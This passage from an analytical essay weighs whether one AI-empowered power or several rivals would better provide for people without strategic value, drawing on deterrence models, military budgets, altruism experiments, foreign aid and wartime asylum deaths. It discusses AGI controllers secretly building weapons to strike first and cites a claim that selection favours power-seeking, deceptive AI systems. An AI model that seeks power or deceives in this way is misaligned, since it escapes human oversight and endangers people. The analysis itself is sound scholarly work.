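A lead matters less if defence is cheaper than attack, because a power can then hold out against a rival that spends much more. It also matters less if the weaker side can retaliate. France has about 290 nuclear warheads and Russia has more than 4,000, but France can deter Russia as long as some of its submarines would survive an attack.

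Advanced AI could make a lead more decisive if it lets the leader improve its systems faster than its rivals can, or find and disable their weapons before they can respond. Secrecy would intensify the competition, since a government that cannot see what its rivals have may prepare for the worst. *Strategic High Skill Immigration* points out that many AI systems could operate online without anyone noticing, whereas nuclear tests are hard to hide. But it adds that a spy can steal far more progress at once by taking software than by taking weapon blueprints. Such theft would help rivals catch up with the leader.

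If *r* is high, the contest may not last. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer found that rivals can keep coexisting only if each extra unit of fighting effort brings much less than the one before. Otherwise one of them tends to take everything, which produces a singleton after all of them have spent resources on fighting. A high *r* therefore both shrinks the surplus and makes it harder to keep several powers.

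### The cost of deterring an attack

States that want only to keep what they have may still need to arm. Robert Powell's *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993) models two states that repeatedly divide their output between consumption and arms and decide whether to attack. The winner of a war takes the loser's resources and no longer needs to arm against it. Each state therefore has to spend part of its output on arms year after year to deter an attack, even if no war ever happens.

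A simplified example shows what determines the cost. Suppose a power produces 100 units, and a rival with 20 units of arms considers seizing them. War would cost the rival 30 units whether it won or lost, so it gains from attacking only if its chance of success is above 30 per cent. That chance is

20 / (20 + *kD*),

where *D* is what the target spends on defence and *k* is how many units of attack each unit of defence offsets. If *k* is 1, the target has to spend about 47 units, or almost half of its output. If defence is five times as efficient, it needs only about 9.

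Machine soldiers could increase the resources needed for deterrence, because a ruler who loses machines does not have to answer to grieving families. If the rival's losses from the war were only 20 units instead of 30, the target would need 80 units of defence instead of 47. But if the target could retaliate by destroying at least 100 units, the rival would gain nothing by attacking, even if it were certain to succeed. The target would then need only enough weapons to survive the attack and strike back.

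A high cost of deterrence can lead to war. Two powers that each spend half their output on arms may decide that fighting once would be cheaper than paying for deterrence forever, especially if the winner could disarm afterwards.

### One power compared with five

In another invented example, rivalry and the averaging of rulers work against each other. Let *V* now be everything the world produces. Each power has an independent 50 per cent chance of being generous, and a generous power gives away 2 per cent of its surplus. Feeding everyone takes 0.1 per cent of *V*.

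A singleton spends nothing on rivals, so it gives 2 per cent of *V* if it is generous and nothing if it is not. On average it gives 1 per cent, but half the time nobody gets any help.

Five equal powers with *r* = 0.5 spend 40 per cent of *V* on rivalry. Their surplus is 60 per cent, and on average they give 0.6 per cent of *V*, well below the singleton's average. But the chance that at least one of them is generous is

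1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97 per cent.

If the five powers divide the prize equally, each has a surplus of 12 per cent of *V*. One generous power among them then gives 0.24 per cent of *V*, more than twice the cost of feeding the whole world. If aid can cross borders, everyone has enough to eat in 97 per cent of cases with five powers and in 50 per cent with a singleton. The singleton gives more on average, but much of that is a large gift in the half of cases where people already have enough to eat.

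If aid stops at borders, this advantage disappears. Each of the five populations then has an even chance of having a generous ruler, so on average half of all people get nothing, as under a singleton.

Raising *r* from 0.5 to 1 cuts each power's surplus to 4 per cent of *V*. One generous power can then give only 0.08 per cent, which is too little to feed the world, so at least two are needed, and the chance of that is 81 per cent. A single generous power is enough until *r* reaches about 0.94, and at 1.25 none of the five has anything to give. In this example, rivalry has to be extreme before it outweighs the benefit of having five independent chances of a generous ruler. That benefit would shrink if the rulers resembled one another or if each waited for another to pay.

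The result also depends on food being very cheap compared with output. Feeding eight billion people at a dollar a day would take about 2.7 per cent of the world's present output. If food cost the same, output would have to grow about 26-fold to bring this share down to 0.1 per cent. At the 18 per cent annual growth in Korinek and Suh's fastest scenarios, that would take about 20 years, and people would have to survive until then. Food could also become more expensive if data centres and solar farms took over farmland.

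### Why rival states still had money for other things

A commenter on *Strategic High Skill Immigration* objects that rival states have long spent heavily on things other than competing with each other. Peacetime military budgets largely support this. Jari Eloranta's survey *Military Spending Patterns in History* puts average military spending between 1870 and 1913 at roughly 2.6 per cent of output in Britain and Germany and just under 4 per cent in France and Russia.

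Countries spent a much larger share of national income on the military during the world wars. In *The Economics of World War II*, Mark Harrison (1998) estimates that the United States' share rose from 1 per cent in 1939 to 42 per cent in 1943.

*Defense Spending*, on a University of California, San Diego, website, puts average American defense spending during the Cold War at 9.5 per cent of output. That figure fits the 1950s and 1960s better than the whole period, since American budget figures show a share below 5 per cent by the late 1970s. Even at the higher level, the United States could afford to introduce public health insurance for the elderly and the poor in 1965.

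The table's figures for 2024 come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tracks military budgets.

| Period | Military spending as a share of output or national income |
|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | Britain and Germany about 2.6%, France and Russia just under 4% |
| 1943 | United States 42%, Britain 55%, Soviet Union 61%, Germany 70% |
| Cold War | United States about 14% in 1953, 9% in 1968, under 5% in the late 1970s |
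| 2002 | United States 3.4%, Britain 2.57%, Germany 1.55% |
| 2024 | World 2.5%, United States 3.4%, China 1.7%, Russia 7.1%, Ukraine 34% |

If the prize is the rivals' whole output, the contest formula gives very rough values of *r* for these shares. With five powers, the world's 2.5 per cent in 2024 implies an *r* of about 0.03. With two, the American share in the 1960s implies about 0.2, and the two coalitions' spending in 1943 implies about 1. But a low share may also mean that the prize was small. Few governments today expect to gain much of a rival's output by defeating it, since occupying a hostile country is expensive and much of its wealth depends on the skills of its people. A conqueror who could take over factories that run themselves could expect to gain more.

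The shares were also low because rivals needed their populations. Workers have to eat, so much of what a country consumes goes to keeping production running, and even Germany in 1943 could not put everything into the war. A human army also has to feed its soldiers, and often their families. If machines replaced both workers and soldiers, a power could cut almost all of this spending without becoming weaker. The shares since 1870 are therefore weaker evidence about future rivals than the objection implies.

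Earlier states spent far less on ordinary people. In *The Sinews of Power* (1989), the historian John Brewer estimates that 75 to 85 per cent of British government spending in the eighteenth century went to the armed forces or to debts from earlier wars. But the government took only a modest share of the country's output, and most people supported themselves by farming or working for wages. People without strategic value might no longer be able to support themselves in these ways.

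Some wartime evidence shows governments favouring useful people when food ran short. During the siege of Leningrad, the Soviet authorities set bread rations by category. At the worst point, in November and December 1941, manual workers received 250 grams a day, while office workers, dependants and children received 125. Hundreds of thousands starved. Britain had more to spare, and from 1940 it provided cheap or free milk for young children and pregnant women, although few of them could soon help win the war. The Leningrad rations support the claim that caring for people without strategic value can become a liability, but the choice became that stark only when food had nearly run out.

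Military budgets have started to rise again. Semafor reports that European Union countries may increase military spending from under 2 per cent of output to 3.5 per cent or more. Raising Britain's spending to 3 per cent would cost about $23 billion more a year, roughly what it spends on public housing. Britain has already cut foreign aid to pay for defence. Governments have to choose between defence and other spending, but these military spending levels are far below the 40 per cent in the example with five powers.

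AI so far makes up only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget, according to Rodriguez's summary of an interview with the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Scharre disputes that the United States and China are in an arms race in AI spending, and describes their rivalry as a competition to adopt the technology. We therefore can't infer from current budgets how much powers would spend once they believed that AI would decide who wins.

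### War between holders of aligned AI

Arms spending reduces what people receive, and a war could also kill them. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd argues that the danger of war would remain even if every AI system obeyed its controllers. He expects developers to build AGI that follows orders, partly because the people in charge of the projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's.

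Someone who controls the first AGI that can improve its own design could use it to stop anyone else from building one. Herd doubts this would be easy. The system might have to sabotage rival projects and then monitor the whole world, and an attempt could fail or set off a nuclear war. If nobody tries, more and more groups get such systems. Any of them could order its system to hide, build factories in secret, make itself more intelligent and develop weapons until it was ready to attack.

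Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, so nobody can punish an attacker in a later round. All the players would prefer peace, but whoever attacks first probably wins, and those who wait risk losing everything. He writes that "the only long-term prize goes to the most vicious", so the survivors might live under the kind of ruler that makes people fear a singleton.

The argument depends on attackers being able to prepare undetected and win before their victims can retaliate. Rivals could use their own AI to look for the energy and materials that factories need. Nuclear states have also kept fighting from escalating for decades, including India and Pakistan, which clashed in 1999 and 2025. Herd accepts that nuclear deterrence is fairly similar and that humanity has survived it so far, but notes that only nine countries have nuclear weapons. He thinks people could survive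 with a handful of powers controlling such systems, but not indefinitely without better ways to coordinate.

The more powers there are, the more pairs of them could go to war. Two powers form one pair, five form ten and twenty form 190. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair has a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophic war every year. The annual risk is then 0.1 per cent with two powers, about 1 per cent with five and about 17 per cent with twenty. Five powers would have a 37 per cent chance of avoiding such a war for a century, compared with 90 per cent for two.

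If a catastrophic war ended all provision, the earlier 97 per cent chance that everyone eats under five powers would fall below the singleton's 50 per cent after 66 years. With two powers, the chance that at least one is generous is only 75 per cent, but the chance of having both peace and a generous power would stay above 50 per cent for about 400 years. Reducing the number of powers therefore makes lasting peace more likely, though it also makes it less likely that any of them is generous. The calculation assumes that a singleton would never have a civil war and that no ruler's generosity ever changes.

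*Strategic High Skill Immigration* cites a study of 16 rivalries between rising and established powers over the past five hundred years, 12 of which led to war. It explains that no outside authority can hold great powers to an agreement, and that a rising power can demand more as it grows. But all 12 wars began before anyone had nuclear weapons. The period since then has been much more peaceful, though it covers only a few decades and the peace depended on each side being able to retaliate.

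Powers that feared a sudden attack might automate their retaliation to respond in time. Scharre, in the interview that Rodriguez summarises, is deeply concerned about automating nuclear command. Leaders want weapons that always work when authorised and never work otherwise, and a faster system leaves people less time to catch a false alarm. Even a machine that followed its instructions perfectly could start a war if it received false information.

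A singleton would remove the danger of war between powers, but creating one could start a war. After discussing the argument with commenters, Herd concluded that the first groups to control AGI would probably try to stop others from getting it, even at considerable risk. He hoped they would instead agree on a worldwide halt to further development and share the benefits widely enough for other governments to accept the halt.

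## What people and states give when they gain nothing by it

The comparison between one power and five assumed that half of all rulers would give away 2 per cent of their surplus to people they did not need. No ruler has been in quite that position. The nearest evidence comes from smaller gifts, such as the money people give to strangers in experiments, the fortunes billionaires give away and the aid governments send abroad. Governments at war have also had to decide how much food to spare for people who could not help them win, and those decisions are some evidence of whether rivalry makes rulers less generous.

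### Why people help one another

Altruism is a puzzle for evolutionary biology, because an animal that gives up food or safety for another should leave fewer offspring than one that does not. William Hamilton proposed a solution in 1964. A gene that makes its carrier help relatives can spread if

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is 1/2 and for first cousins it is 1/8, so helping a cousin pays only if the benefit is more than eight times the cost. Biologists call this kin selection.

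People also help those who can return the favour, which Robert Trivers (1971) called reciprocal altruism. If a helper gives up 1 unit of benefit and would get 3 in return, helping leaves them better off on average as long as the chance of a return is above one in three. Reputation gives people a reason to help more widely, because those who can choose whom to hunt with, trade with or marry prefer generous partners. Generous people therefore attract better partners, through what biologists call partner choice. A group whose members make sacrifices for one another may also defeat a group whose members do not.

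These explanations give little reason to expect a ruler to care for people without strategic value. Few of them are his relatives, they have little to give in return, and he can win wars without them. Partner choice might help them if the ruler wants to impress someone whose support he still needs, such as an ally or a senior official. A singleton's ruler would have fewer people to impress, since there would be no other powers.

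Natural selection gave people compassion, but they feel it when they see signs that someone is in need, and they rarely stop to work out whether helping will benefit their genes. People adopt unrelated children, nurse injured birds and tip waiters in towns they will never revisit. A few hundred Americans a year give a kidney to a stranger. Similarly, people still feel sexual desire when they use contraception. A ruler who cared about his people before AI replaced them would therefore not automatically stop caring afterwards.

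Compassion does depend on what people see. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid participants five dollars and invited them to give some of it to a charity working against hunger in Africa. Those who read about one named girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. A ruler knows nearly all of his subjects only as statistics. Unkind motives, such as hostility towards outsiders, can also outlast their usefulness.

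### Giving to an anonymous stranger

Economists measure altruism with the dictator game. An experimenter gives one participant some money and lets them share any part of it with an anonymous stranger, who can do nothing in return. In *Dictator Games* (2011), Christoph Engel combined the results of 616 versions of the game. On average, participants gave away 28 per cent of the money. About 36 per cent of them gave nothing, 17 per cent gave exactly half and 5 per cent gave everything.

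Much of the generosity in dictator games disappears when the rules change slightly. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, John List (2007) found that about seven in ten participants gave something when they could only give or keep. When they could also take up to five dollars from the other person, only about one in ten gave anything. Some of the apparent generosity in the ordinary game must come from not wanting to choose the meanest option. The version with taking is closer to the position of a ruler whose subjects have no leverage, because such a ruler can always take from them as well as give.

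Other participants give because someone expects them to. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes (2006) let participants either divide ten dollars with another person or leave with nine, in which case the other person would never learn about the game. Of 40 participants, 11 took the nine dollars. They could have kept all ten by staying, and leaving gave the other person nothing, so they paid a dollar to avoid being expected to share.

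Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy found more encouraging results among wealthy people in *Giving Behavior of Millionaires* (2015). They ran the dictator game with Dutch people who had at least a million euros in the bank, paired with people on low incomes. The millionaires gave away about 70 per cent of 100 euros, more than any earlier group had given. They gave less when the other person could reject an unfair offer and leave both with nothing, so they were more generous to people without leverage than to people who had some. But 100 euros is a trivial sum to a millionaire, so the result is weak evidence of how the same person would act if they controlled a country.

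### Whether conflict makes people more generous

Research on war mostly suggests that people who have lived through it are more altruistic than those who have not, at least toward members of their own group. If competition made people less altruistic in general, we would expect the opposite.

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated how fighting between groups might have shaped human altruism. Each simulated person was either altruistic or not, and either tolerant or "parochial", meaning hostile to outsiders. Each of the 20 groups had 26 adults and about 78 people in all, which could represent an alliance of three of the bands people lived in before about 7,000 years ago.

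An altruist in the model gave up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 group members shared. The altruist's own share was less than 0.001, so selfish members of the same group always did better. Hostility to other groups also meant a loss, because a tolerant person could gain up to 0.026 from peaceful dealings with another group and a parochial person gained nothing. When either group had enough parochial members, the two groups were hostile to each other, and they were more likely to go to war if one had many more fighters. Only people who were both parochial and altruistic fought, since selfish people would not risk death for their group. In each war 14 per cent of the fighters died, and the winners' children replaced the dead on both sides.

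In the simulation, altruism and hostility could spread only together. Over many thousands of generations, the population spent most of its time in one of two conditions. Either most people were tolerant and selfish and about a quarter of encounters between groups were hostile, or two-thirds of people were altruistic toward their own group and hostile to others, and three-quarters of encounters were hostile. In the warlike condition, war killed 3.6 per cent of the population in each generation, less than a third of what archaeological and ethnographic evidence suggests for early humans. The population could switch between the two conditions in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

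Choi and Bowles warn that nobody has found genes like the ones in their model, and they cite ample evidence that teaching and experience can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders. Even if the model is right about the past, the altruism it describes helps only members of the same group and persists because groups need people who will fight. Machine soldiers would remove that need, although motives that had already evolved could last much longer.

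Studies of real wars have found a similar pattern. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), Bauer, Blattman and colleagues reanalysed data from 16 studies comparing people in the same society who had suffered more or less wartime violence. Those who had suffered more joined more local groups and took more part in community affairs. In experiments such as the dictator game, they were also more generous towards members of their own group, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would move an average person to roughly the 60th percentile.

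The gain did not clearly extend to outsiders. The average effect on behaviour towards them was 0.04 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and based on four estimates. In one of the studies, people in Sierra Leone divided rewards with someone from either their own village or a distant one. Eight years after the violence, its direct victims were 23 percentage points less selfish towards fellow villagers than other people were, but no less selfish towards people from distant villages. Children in Georgia showed the same difference between classmates and outsiders six months after the 2008 war with Russia. Young footballers in Sierra Leone who had experienced more violence gave more to teammates, but not to opponents, and received more yellow and red cards.

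It matters who counts as a member of the group. In Tajikistan, where the civil war had set neighbours against each other, people who had experienced more violence trusted others from their own village less. Evidence from Liberia is more encouraging. Alexandra Hartman and Benjamin Morse found that Liberians who had suffered violence in their own civil war later took in more refugees from Ivory Coast, and discriminated less against those of other ethnic and religious groups. Bauer and colleagues left this study out of their averages because it measured something different.

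These results are weaker evidence about rulers than they first appear. Victims of war may cooperate more because they have lost their property and depend on neighbours for help, in which case their generosity would be partly self-interested. Violent crime seems to have about the same effect as war, so the cause may be violence in general rather than conflict between groups. The studies also compare individuals within one society, so they cannot show whether a whole country becomes more generous when it goes to war. Their subjects had been victims or soldiers, whereas the people who control a power's AI might spend a war in safety.

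Still, this research doesn't support the idea that conflict makes people selfish toward everyone. A ruler facing a foreign enemy might feel closer to his own citizens, including those who cannot help him, but foreigners and unpopular minorities would have much less reason to hope for his care.

### What the very rich give

A billionaire can meet his needs many times over, and nobody can make him give away the rest, except through taxes. The very rich are therefore the nearest living equivalent to a ruler without rivals.

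Participants in an online debate disagreed about who would benefit if AI did exactly what its controllers wanted. The opening argument was that people are mostly selfish most of the time, so nearly everything AI produced would go to its controllers. One participant supported this with *Forbes* magazine's 2023 list of the 400 richest Americans, who had given away less than 6 per cent of their wealth. Another was encouraged by the same figure, taking it as a sign that controllers would devote closer to a tenth of their resources than a thousandth to other people.

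ThinkAdvisor (2023) reports the same result from that year's list, with total gifts of more than $250 billion. The share has fallen since. *Najbogatijih 400 Amerikanaca doniralo svega 4,4 posto bogatstva* (2026), in Forbes' Bosnian edition, reports that the 400 people on the 2026 list have given at least $366 billion over their lifetimes. That is 4.4 per cent of their wealth, down from 5 per cent in 2024 and 4.6 per cent in 2025. Their combined fortunes grew by $1.4 trillion in a year, while their recorded lifetime giving grew by $47 billion, or about 3 cents for each extra dollar. The comparison is rough because the people on the list change from year to year.

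The average hides enormous differences between individuals.

| Share of fortune given away | People on the 2026 list |
|---|---|
| Less than 1% | 177 |
| 1% to 4.99% | 138 |
| 5% to 9.99% | 38 |
| 10% to 19.99% | 17 |
| 20% or more | 13 |
| Too little information | 17 |

George Soros has given away 74 per cent of his fortune and Warren Buffett 33.5 per cent, and together they account for more than a quarter of everything the 400 have given. Forbes estimates that 45 people on the list have given nothing or almost nothing. The largest fortune is near that end of the range, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*. The average of 4.4 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how a singleton's ruler would behave, because a single ruler could give as large a share as Soros or almost nothing.

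If rulers were as generous as people picked at random from the 383 whose giving is known, the chance that one ruler would give away at least 1 per cent would be 54 per cent, close to the even chance assumed in the comparison between one power and five. With five independent rulers, the chance that at least one would give that much is 98 per cent, but the chance that at least one would give away 20 per cent or more is only 16 per cent. As before, these odds favour several powers only if their rulers differ from one another, rivalry leaves them enough to give, and aid can cross borders.

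The true figures could be higher or lower. *Forbes* counts only money that charities have received, not money held in foundations or promised for later. It also drops people from the list once they have given almost everything away, as it did with Chuck Feeney, a co-founder of Duty Free Shoppers who gave away more than $8 billion. But promised money is often slow to arrive. Fortune (2025) reports that only nine of the 256 people who signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give at least half of one's fortune to charity, have followed through. Some of the others still have time, since they can fulfil the pledge in their wills. By Fortune's count, American billionaires donated or pledged about $185 billion over a decade, or 3.25 per cent of their wealth.

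Gifts of this kind also bring tax relief, admiration and influence, so they are not pure altruism. *The Myth of the Generous Billionaire* (Fowler, 2026) argues that the givers sacrifice nothing either, and cites Buffett's remark in 2010 that he had never given up a meal or a vacation to give. This is a fair objection to praising billionaires, but it matters less to people who depend on a ruler. They need his gift to be large enough, whether or not he notices the loss. In a much richer world, even 1 per cent of his wealth might be plenty.

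A more serious problem is that billionaires die, and one participant in the debate argued that money left to charity after death proves little because the owner has no other use for it by then. Rulers with advanced AI might live much longer and find more uses for their resources. Another participant asked what difference it could make to own ten thousand stars instead of two or three, and someone replied that it could mean living for ten thousand units of time instead of two or three. If resources could buy extra life without limit, even the richest owner would not have plenty to spare.

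Laws, newspapers and public opinion also constrain billionaires, but a ruler could escape them. Much of billionaires' giving never reaches the people who need it most. ThinkAdvisor lists climate projects and university endowments alongside cures for disease. A ruler could give generously to science or monuments while his people went hungry.

How people got their fortunes may affect how much they give away. International Business Times UK reports that Cecilia Conrad, who runs the philanthropic organisation Lever for Change, told *Forbes* that women and people who did not make their own money often seem less attached to it. If she is right, rulers who fought for power might be less generous than those who inherited it or were elected. This would apply equally to a singleton that emerged from a contest and to rival powers whose leaders had all come through one.

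### What governments give to foreigners

Foreign aid is a good test of whether governments give when they gain nothing, because recipients cannot vote in the donor's elections, pay its taxes or serve in its army. But they can be useful to the donor in other ways, which governments have considered closely when giving aid.

In *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?* (2000), Alberto Alesina and David Dollar found that colonial history and political alliances explained where aid went at least as well as poverty or good policy did. A badly run dictatorship could receive more from its former coloniser than an equally poor but better-governed country that had never been a colony. France favoured its former colonies, Japan favoured countries that voted with it at the United Nations, and about a third of American aid went to Egypt and Israel. The Nordic countries, by contrast, gave more to the poorest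 countries and to those with good institutions.

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, 2006) isolates the effect of a country's usefulness on the aid it receives. Ten of the council's fifteen seats rotate among countries that serve for two years. A country gains a valuable vote when it joins and loses it when it leaves, while its people's needs stay much the same. American aid to a developing country rose by an average of 59 per cent, or about $16 million a year, while the country served. The increase was about $45 million in years when the council had important decisions to make, and it ended soon after the country left.

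The extra money did not necessarily help anyone poor. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, two of the political scientists behind selectorate theory, compared countries that served on the council with similar countries that did not in *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership* (2010). They report that the economies of countries that served shrank by 3.5 per cent relative to the others over four years, and that these countries also became less democratic. A government that pays for a vote has no need to check how the money is spent.

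Fear of a rival led Western governments to give more aid during the Cold War. After it ended, the rich donor countries' aid fell from 0.33 per cent of their combined national income in 1992 to 0.22 per cent in 1997, and the American figure fell by more than half, to 0.09 per cent. Many governments were also trying to reduce their deficits, which could explain part of the fall. But Anne Boschini and Anders Olofsgård (2007), in *Foreign Aid: An Instrument for Fighting Communism?*, studied 17 donors between 1970 and 1997 and found that aid rose and fell with the Eastern bloc's military spending during the Cold War, but not after 1990.

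Aid recovered after 2000 and had grown by more than half by 2010, although no rival on the scale of the Soviet Union had appeared. The attacks of September 2001 were one reason. *Changing Aid Regimes?* (Fleck and Kilby, 2010) found that American aid increased during the war on terror but that need mattered less in deciding which of the main recipients got it. Some of the increase had no military purpose. In 2003 the United States began a programme against HIV, mostly in African countries of little strategic importance, and it credits the programme with saving about 25 million lives.

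Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade went further. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimate that it cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of national income a year between 1808 and 1867, and that about 5,000 sailors died in it. Most of the cost came from lost trade and more expensive sugar. Britain gained little and gave an advantage to competitors who kept using slaves. The people it helped had no leverage over Britain. Kaufmann and Pape explain the campaign mainly by the religious convictions of a minority whose votes governments needed in Parliament.

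Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, at the height of the war with Napoleon, so serious rivalry did not prevent this generosity. But Britain's control of the seas after 1815 made the ban far easier to enforce. A weaker navy could not have searched other countries' ships for half a century. This somewhat supports the view that a power without close rivals is freer to act on its values.

But rivalry between states can also take money from people with no strategic value, and recent British policy is a direct example. In February 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, cited the threat from Russia when he announced that aid would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to pay for a rise in defence spending from 2.3 to 2.5 per cent of output. Aid was a small part of the budget, but the cut covered nearly all of the increase, and voters' own benefits and services were not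 cut to fund it. The development minister, Anneliese Dodds, resigned in protest.

The wider decline in aid is harder to blame on rivalry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that its main group of donors gave $212 billion in 2024, or 0.33 per cent of their national income. That was 7.1 per cent less than in 2023 after inflation, and in mid-2025 the OECD projected a further fall of 9 to 17 per cent for that year. Budget pressure and domestic politics explain much of this. Britain had already cut its aid target from 0.7 to 0.5 per cent in 2021, citing the cost of the pandemic. The United States closed its main aid agency in 2025, and its secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that every programme should make America safer, stronger or more prosperous. Most aid for people who offered none of these things would fail that test, even if America had no rival.

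Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had pushed aid to record levels just before the decline. Total aid rose by more than a tenth in 2022. Aid to Ukraine jumped from under $1 billion to about $16 billion, and donors also counted as aid much of what they spent on housing refugees at home. Their direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by about 8 per cent in the same year. Ukrainians were in desperate need, and many people in donor countries sympathised with them. But Ukraine, unlike the countries of sub-Saharan Africa, was also fighting the donors' main military rival.

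### Patients in wartime institutions

Psychiatric patients in wartime depended on governments that were short of food and had no military use for them. The patients could not grow or buy extra food or move somewhere safer, and few people outside would notice how they were treated.

In England and Wales during the First World War, the army took over some asylums for wounded soldiers, and the authorities crowded their patients into the rest. Rations shrank, nurses left for the war, and tuberculosis spread. About a fifth of asylum patients died in 1918, roughly twice the usual proportion, although influenza caused some of those deaths. Germany suffered worse shortages because of the British naval blockade. The psychiatrist Heinz Faulstich, who studied the asylums' records, estimated that about 70,000 more patients died in German asylums during the war than would have in peacetime.

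Similar deaths occurred in France under German occupation. The historian Isabelle von Bueltzingsloewen, in *L'Hécatombe des fous* (2007), estimates that about 45,000 patients died of hunger and its effects. She found no plan by the Vichy government to let them die, though some earlier writers had suspected one. Official rations were too small for anyone to live on, and most people survived by finding food elsewhere, which patients could not do. In December 1942 the government granted them extra rations, and the death rate began to fall. Officials could therefore have saved many of them earlier without giving up much, even in a poor and occupied country.

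In these three cases, scarcity created the danger without anyone deciding that the patients should die. The patients suffered most because they had no leverage and were easy to overlook.

The Nazi killing of disabled people was a deliberate policy rooted in ideology. In 1920 the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche published a book arguing for the destruction of "life unworthy of life". The Nazi government passed a compulsory sterilisation law in July 1933, in peacetime, and doctors sterilised about 400,000 people under it. Hitler authorised the killing of patients in the autumn of 1939 and backdated the order to 1 September, the day Germany invaded Poland. By August 1941 staff of the T4 programme had murdered more than 70,000 people in gas chambers. After protests, including a sermon by the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen, Hitler halted the gassings, but doctors and nurses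 went on killing patients with drugs and starvation. Historians estimate that 250,000 to 300,000 people died across German-controlled Europe.

The organisers did use arguments about scarcity. Their forms included a question about whether each patient could do useful work, and their statisticians calculated how much food and money each death would save. The war also gave them secrecy, and the army's demand for hospital beds gave them a pretext. But Germany was not starving in 1939, and Britain needed beds too but did not kill patients to free them. The programme also murdered Jewish patients whether or not they could work. Usefulness influenced which of the other patients died, but it cannot explain why a government decided to murder patients.

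More food might have saved most of the patients who died in England and France, but it would not have saved those whom the Nazi government had decided to kill. A rich singleton could avoid scarcity and still be ruled by people with murderous beliefs. Rivalry can make such beliefs worse, because ideas about national strength make weaker citizens look like a burden, but the beliefs can also arise without it. Sweden, neutral in both world wars, sterilised about 63,000 people between the 1930s and the 1970s, many of them under pressure.

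### Less help, or help for different people

Rivalry could reduce what states give to people who bring them no advantage in two ways. It could make states less willing or able to help these people, or it could lead states to spend more on people who do bring an advantage. The Security Council payments fit only the second, because the United States paid for votes and the data can be explained without any change in its concern for the poor. Cold War aid and the jump in aid to Ukraine also fit the second.

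Britain's decision in 2025 is better evidence for the stronger claim, because a government facing a military threat openly took money from people who could do nothing for it. The deaths in English, German and French asylums also fit, since patients who had received adequate care in peacetime lost it during a war. But all of these patients lived in states that were fighting for survival or had already lost. Ordinary peacetime rivalry has never produced anything comparable, and a richer world would face scarcity that severe only if its powers spent nearly everything on competing.

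The 1990s are evidence against the view that a power without rivals will be generous. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had fewer rivals and more to spare than at any time since 1945. Its defence spending fell from over 5 per cent of output in 1990 to about 3 per cent in 2000, yet for most of the decade it gave less to poor countries. It could have given more, but not enough Americans in power wanted to. The HIV programme came later, under a president who wanted to give more.

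Even a shift in spending towards useful people would be dangerous after AI. If most people have nothing useful left to offer, rival powers will spend the money on data centres, mines and weapons instead, and people will receive only what others give out of altruism.

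## Whether generous powers are outcompeted over time

A power that can afford this year to help people it does not need may still fall behind if a rival invests the same money and grows faster. The contest model measured what rivals have left at one moment, so it does not capture this slower growth. Over generations, generous powers might shrink relative to the others until powers that give nothing own most of the world's resources.

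### The case that generosity loses

Natural selection can act on any population, living or not, whose members differ, pass on their traits and multiply at different rates because of them. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet these conditions, since developers copy and modify the systems that do best and drop the rest. He expected companies and armies under competitive pressure to favour systems that gain power and deceive others. He also pointed out that species that are selfish towards other species usually have an advantage over those that are not. Bostrom had a similar worry about beings that give up friendship and games to multiply faster.

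Hendrycks was mainly concerned with AI systems that have goals of their own. Narrowly aligned AI gives to people if its controllers tell it to, so selection would have to act on the controllers. States fit the theory poorly because they are few, rarely disappear and do not have offspring. A new ruler can also change how generous a state is. Firms fit better, since many fail every year and investors move money from slow-growing companies to fast-growing ones.

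Some pessimists claim that competition among several powers would destroy more than 90 per cent of the value that would otherwise survive. They rely largely on models of AI races, in which developers neglect safety to finish first. Those models may be right about accidents, but they describe a race to build a technology and do not show that a power which feeds people falls further behind every year.

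### What giving costs in growth

Suppose two powers start out equal and would each grow by 20 per cent a year if they reinvested all their output. One of them spends 1 per cent of its output on caring for people. It reinvests the other 99 per cent, so it grows by 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 per cent a year. After 50 years, its rival is larger by a factor of

(1.2 / 1.198)⁵⁰ ≈ 1.09.

If care takes 10 per cent of output, growth falls to 18 per cent and the rival ends up about 2.3 times as large.

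| What the generous power spends on care | Rival's size after 50 years (generous power = 1) | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of output every year | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| 10% of output every year | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| 1% of output in the first year, then the same amount each year | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10% of output in the first year, then the same amount each year | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The last two rows show what happens if the cost of care does not rise as the economy grows. The generous power falls slightly behind its rival at first, but care soon takes up such a small share of its output that the two grow at almost the same rate. If it spent 2.7 per cent of its output on care at first, about what feeding the world would take today, and never raised the amount, its rival would end up only about 3 per cent larger.

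Assuming a fixed cost is more realistic for food and medicine than for land. If people live on a tenth of the land that a power could otherwise cover with solar farms and data centres, the value of what it gives up rises with the economy, so its position is closer to the second row than to the fourth. The same is true if the population grows quickly, or if people expect to share in the new wealth and the power agrees.

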